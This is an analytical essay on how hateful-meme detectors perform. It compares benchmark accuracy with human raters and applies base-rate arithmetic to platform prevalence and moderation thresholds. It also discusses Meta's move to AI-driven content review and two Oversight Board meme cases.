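$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

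If scores for hateful and non-hateful memes follow bell curves of equal width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, human accuracy of 84.7% gives $d = 2.05$ and an AUROC of about 92.6. RA-HMD's AUROC of 91.1 gives $d = 1.90$ and a best accuracy of about 83.0%, close to the 82.1% it achieved. Nobody has checked whether the bell curves fit human raters, but the calculation suggests that the best published AUROC is slightly below what people would get if they scored how confident they were that each meme was hateful.

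Comparing accuracy leads to the same conclusion without assuming normal distributions. ProKDA, the best detector, scores 83.5% and the human raters score 84.7%, a difference of 12 memes in 1,000. Sampling error is about two points either way, so the detector and the raters are about level on this test set.

ProKDA's result is a real achievement, though part of it may come from learning the annotators' habits from the training labels. Facebook AI's raters also worked alone, and the majority verdict of three raters would probably match the labels more often than one rater's verdict does.

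A fairer test would have people and models judge the same memes against the same labels, with people giving graded ratings. If graded ratings are too expensive, publishing the raters' false alarm and miss rates separately would be enough. Researchers could then set a detector's threshold to match the raters' false alarm rate and compare the share of hateful memes each catches.

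## From a benchmark score to decisions on a platform

ProKDA classifies 83.5% of the seen test set correctly, but about half of those memes are hateful, whereas hateful posts are rare on a social platform. If one meme in 1,000 were hateful and a detector were right 83.5% of the time on both classes, then out of a million memes it would catch 835 of the 1,000 hateful ones and wrongly flag 164,835 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

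ProKDA's errors are not split evenly between the classes, but its actual error rates on the test set raise that share only to 0.7%.

The calculation is simplest in odds. If $\pi$ is the share of memes that are hateful, $t$ the share of hateful memes flagged and $f$ the share of harmless memes flagged, then

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

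For this detector, $t/f$ is 0.835/0.165, or about 5. A flag therefore raises the odds that a meme is hateful from 1:1 to about 5:1 on a balanced test set, and from 1:999 to about 1:197 on the platform.

A single meme's score needs the same correction. Suppose that on a balanced test set, 99% of the memes scored 0.99 are hateful, which is odds of 99 to 1. On a platform where one meme in 1,000 is hateful, the odds that a meme with that score is hateful are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

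The example probably overstates false alarms. Most harmless memes in the seen test set are confounders, and an ordinary joke about Mondays should be easier to classify. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless memes and still caught 83.5% of the hateful ones, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

### How rare hateful content is

The figure of one in 1,000 comes from Facebook's first estimate of how often users see hate speech. Culliford's *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views* reported in November 2020 that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 content views in the third quarter included hate speech. Meta calls this measure prevalence. It is based on views, so a post that a million people see raises it far more than one that nobody sees.

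In July 2026, Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, gave a lower figure to an Australian public inquiry, the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion. He put hateful conduct at roughly 0.02% of content, or one item in 5,000, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026). At that rate, only about one in 1,000 of the example detector's flags would be correct. The overview of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, gives no figure for hateful conduct but describes prevalence as steady in most areas.

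Neither number is specific to memes, which may be hateful more often than other posts. Both numbers also depend on Meta's rules. In January 2025 the company lifted restrictions on what people may say about topics such as immigration and gender, so some posts that counted as hate speech in 2020 no longer do.

Critics doubt the prevalence measure. After the 2025 changes, Meta took action on about 79% fewer hateful items on Facebook but reported little change in prevalence. Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that this should be possible only if nobody would have seen the removed posts or the measure misses much of the hate. The looser rules may also explain this, because a post that no longer breaks them drops out of both figures.

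The institute prefers to count views per person, and estimates 577,430 views of hateful material a year per 100,000 Australian Facebook users. That is nearly six per user, which fits a prevalence of 0.02% if each person sees about 80 posts a day. Both measures describe the same quantity on different scales, but the percentage is the useful one for choosing a threshold.

### Stricter thresholds and user reports

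The bell-curve model above gives a rough estimate of how much a stricter threshold would help. A detector that is 83.5% accurate on both classes has curves about 1.95 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 92. The last two columns of the table show the share of the detector's flags that are correct, first among all memes and then in a queue of user-reported memes, assumed to be 10% hateful.

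| Harmless memes flagged | Hateful memes caught | Correct flags, all memes | Correct flags, reported memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 83.5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 35% | 3.4% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 11% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 28% | 98% |

When the detector scans all memes, most of its flags are wrong even at the strictest threshold, and it misses 96% of the hateful ones. When it scans only the queue of reported memes, four in five flags are correct at a threshold that catches a third of the hateful memes, because user reports have already filtered out most of the harmless ones.

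The queue figures understate false alarms, because people report memes that look offensive, and the harmless ones among them are harder than average to classify. Reports also don't help find hateful memes shared among people who enjoy them, since those people are unlikely to complain.

The far ends of the bell curves are guesses, and the standard test sets are too small to check them. A detector that raises no false alarms on the seen test set's 510 harmless memes could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%. Among a million memes with 1,000 hateful ones, that rate would produce about 6,000 false alarms, so six in seven flags would be wrong even if the detector caught every hateful meme. For nine in ten flags to be correct, a detector that catches half the hateful memes can wrongly flag only about one in 18,000 harmless memes.

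### Automatic removal or human review

A detector that is far too unreliable to remove memes by itself can still save reviewers a lot of work. At the threshold that flags 1% of harmless memes, it sends reviewers about 10,300 of every million memes, of which 353 are hateful. That is one hateful meme in 29, compared with one in 1,000 if reviewers looked at memes at random.

Human review does not remove the base-rate problem. Suppose one reviewer checks each flagged meme and is right 84.7% of the time, like the annotators on the seen test set. The reviewer removes 299 of the 353 flagged memes that are hateful, but also about 1,530 of the 9,990 that are harmless, so only 16% of removals are correct. If removal requires two reviewers to agree, and their mistakes are independent, 52% of removals are correct. Reviewers probably do better on ordinary memes, which are easier than the test memes. But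 their mistakes are not independent, because two people can miss the same reference.

The threshold for removing a meme automatically depends on how much worse a wrongful removal is than a hateful meme left up. A platform that considers them equally bad should remove a meme when it is more likely hateful than not. One that considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad should remove a meme only when the probability that it is hateful is at least 90%. Both rules require probabilities corrected for the platform's own share of hateful memes, or the detector will remove far too much. A platform can use a lower threshold for less drastic measures, such as showing a meme to fewer people until someone has checked it.

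Since January 2025, Meta has left most potentially hateful posts up until a user reports them, while its AI still searches for material such as terrorist propaganda and child abuse. Good told the Royal Commission that removing content proactively carries "a significant risk of over-enforcement" and that the old system had restricted Jewish users who were speaking out against antisemitism. Detectors tested on benchmarks also mistake counterspeech for hateful content.

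Information Age reports that the number of hateful items acted on fell from about 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 on Facebook, and from 7.4 million to 2 million on Instagram. Good could not tell the commission how much of the drop came from the switch to reports. The totals do not show how many of the earlier removals were mistakes, so they are not enough to judge whether the change was an improvement.

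At least four antisemitic posts that appeared on Facebook during the hearings stayed up after an initial check, and Meta removed them only when someone asked for a second review. By contrast, TikTok's representative told the commission that 98% of the content the company removed in Australia in the first quarter of 2026, across all its rules, came down before any user reported it.

### Meta's figures and its employees' criticism

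Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. For the first half of 2026 it reports about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures combine all kinds of violation, so they don't show how precise the removals of hateful memes are.

A low error rate can also mean many mistakes on a large platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people post each quarter, which could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. The same page reports that a software bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

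Meta is now replacing much of its human review with AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company wants AI's share to exceed 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

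According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it does consistently better than existing methods. In early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The page also gives results for scams and impersonation, but none for hate.

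In November 2026 Meta told The Guardian that, on average, the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both percentages are relative to the reviewers' results. If reviewers made 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones, and if a "mistake" means a wrong removal, the new systems would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrong ones. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%, a modest improvement.

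Meta employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that users find it harder to get these mistakes corrected because some teams have lost a third to a half of their staff. These are impressions, without error rates, from unnamed people whose colleagues are losing their jobs. But they are consistent with Meta's average. If the new systems made 20% fewer mistakes in the languages that account for 80% of all mistakes, and 15% more in the rest, the total would still fall by 13%.

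Separate figures for each language would resolve this, but Meta has not published them. Its March page reports only coverage, which grew from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online. An average over languages would be hard to interpret for hateful memes anyway, because annotators from different countries disagree about which memes are hateful. According to Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*, Good also told the Royal Commission that Meta does not track hateful conduct by the group it targets. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the systems protect some groups worse than others.

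Appeals are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes. According to Meta's March page, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who lose an account by mistake often find that AI handles their appeal too. If the second system resembles the first, it will tend to repeat the error.

### Two memes before the Oversight Board

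The Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, has published detailed histories of individual memes. Its *Holocaust Denial* (2024) concerns an Instagram post from September 2020 in which a cartoon character presents false claims denying the Holocaust as facts. Meta did not explicitly ban Holocaust denial until October 2020.

Users reported the post six times. For four of the reports, automated systems either classified the post as harmless or closed the report without review under rules from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Meta had fewer reviewers. Human reviewers handled the other two, one before the ban and one in May 2023, and left the post up both times. The user who reported it in 2023 appealed, but Meta's systems closed the appeal automatically under the same pandemic rules, which were still in force three years later. Meta removed the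 post only after the Board had chosen the case.

The denial was in the meme's text, so a program that could read the text had the information it needed to detect the denial. Combining image and text better would not have helped with the reports that automation closed unread. The post also had fewer than 500 views, so a queue that ranks memes by views would have put it near the bottom.

The Board asked Meta how well it enforced its ban on Holocaust denial, and Meta had no data. Its reviewers marked posts as "hate speech" without recording the type, and did not have to give a reason for leaving a post up. The Board recommended more detailed labels, partly because they would be better training data for classifiers. In its response to the decision, *Holocaust Denial Post*, Meta committed to confirming publicly whether the pandemic rules had ended.

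The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision concerns a comment that Facebook wrongly removed. A user in the United States had posted a familiar cartoon of a sweating figure choosing between two buttons, with a Turkish flag in place of the figure's face. One button was labeled with a denial of the Armenian genocide and the other with a claim that the victims deserved it. Another user reported the comment, and two human moderators decided that it broke the rules, but they chose different rules. The decision mentions no automated step.

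A majority of the Board concluded that the meme mocked the Turkish government for holding two incompatible positions, and ordered Facebook to restore it. A minority thought the user's intent was unclear. The second button's text, read alone, is an attack on Armenians, but the flag and the format attribute that statement to someone else. The majority also took the "thinking face" emoji in the post as a sign of sarcasm, a clue that a detector would not have if it received only the meme.

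The Board asked that moderators get more time and access to local experts, and that people review appeals invoking an exception such as satire or condemnation. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes the company's commitment to let users name such an exception when they appeal. This gives a reviewer, human or automated, information that no detector can extract from the image.

In 2026, the Board collected public comments on the use of language models in moderation. In its submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, accepts that these models may review more content, explain decisions better and leave people more time for hard cases. It is concerned about coded language, humour and inconsistent enforcement against accounts with many followers. It also wants moderation to cover comments,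 usernames and audio as well as posts. The two-buttons meme was a comment, so a detector that scans only posts would have missed it. CyberWell supports its points with examples, which show that the failures occur but not how often.

### Buying a detector

Smaller platforms can buy moderation as a service, but not every service judges a meme's picture and words together. In 2024 Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety offered a preview feature that accepted an image and its text in one request, scored them for hate and other categories, and could run OCR on the image. OpenAI's moderation service accepted images from September 2024, but at launch its hate score covered only the text in the request, so a platform had to extract the overlaid text itself. Amazon's Rekognition recognised hate symbols in pictures and read text through a separate operation, so the customer had to combine the results.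 Companies change these products often, so a buyer should check the current documentation to see whether the hate score uses the image and whether OCR runs automatically.

A platform can check any detector's flags with little labeling. If people label a random 300 of the flagged memes and find 270 of them hateful, then 90% of the flags are correct, give or take about three points. Estimating how many hateful memes the detector misses takes much more labeling, because if one meme in 1,000 is hateful, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten hateful ones. User reports turn up some of the missed memes with little effort, but only the kinds that people report.
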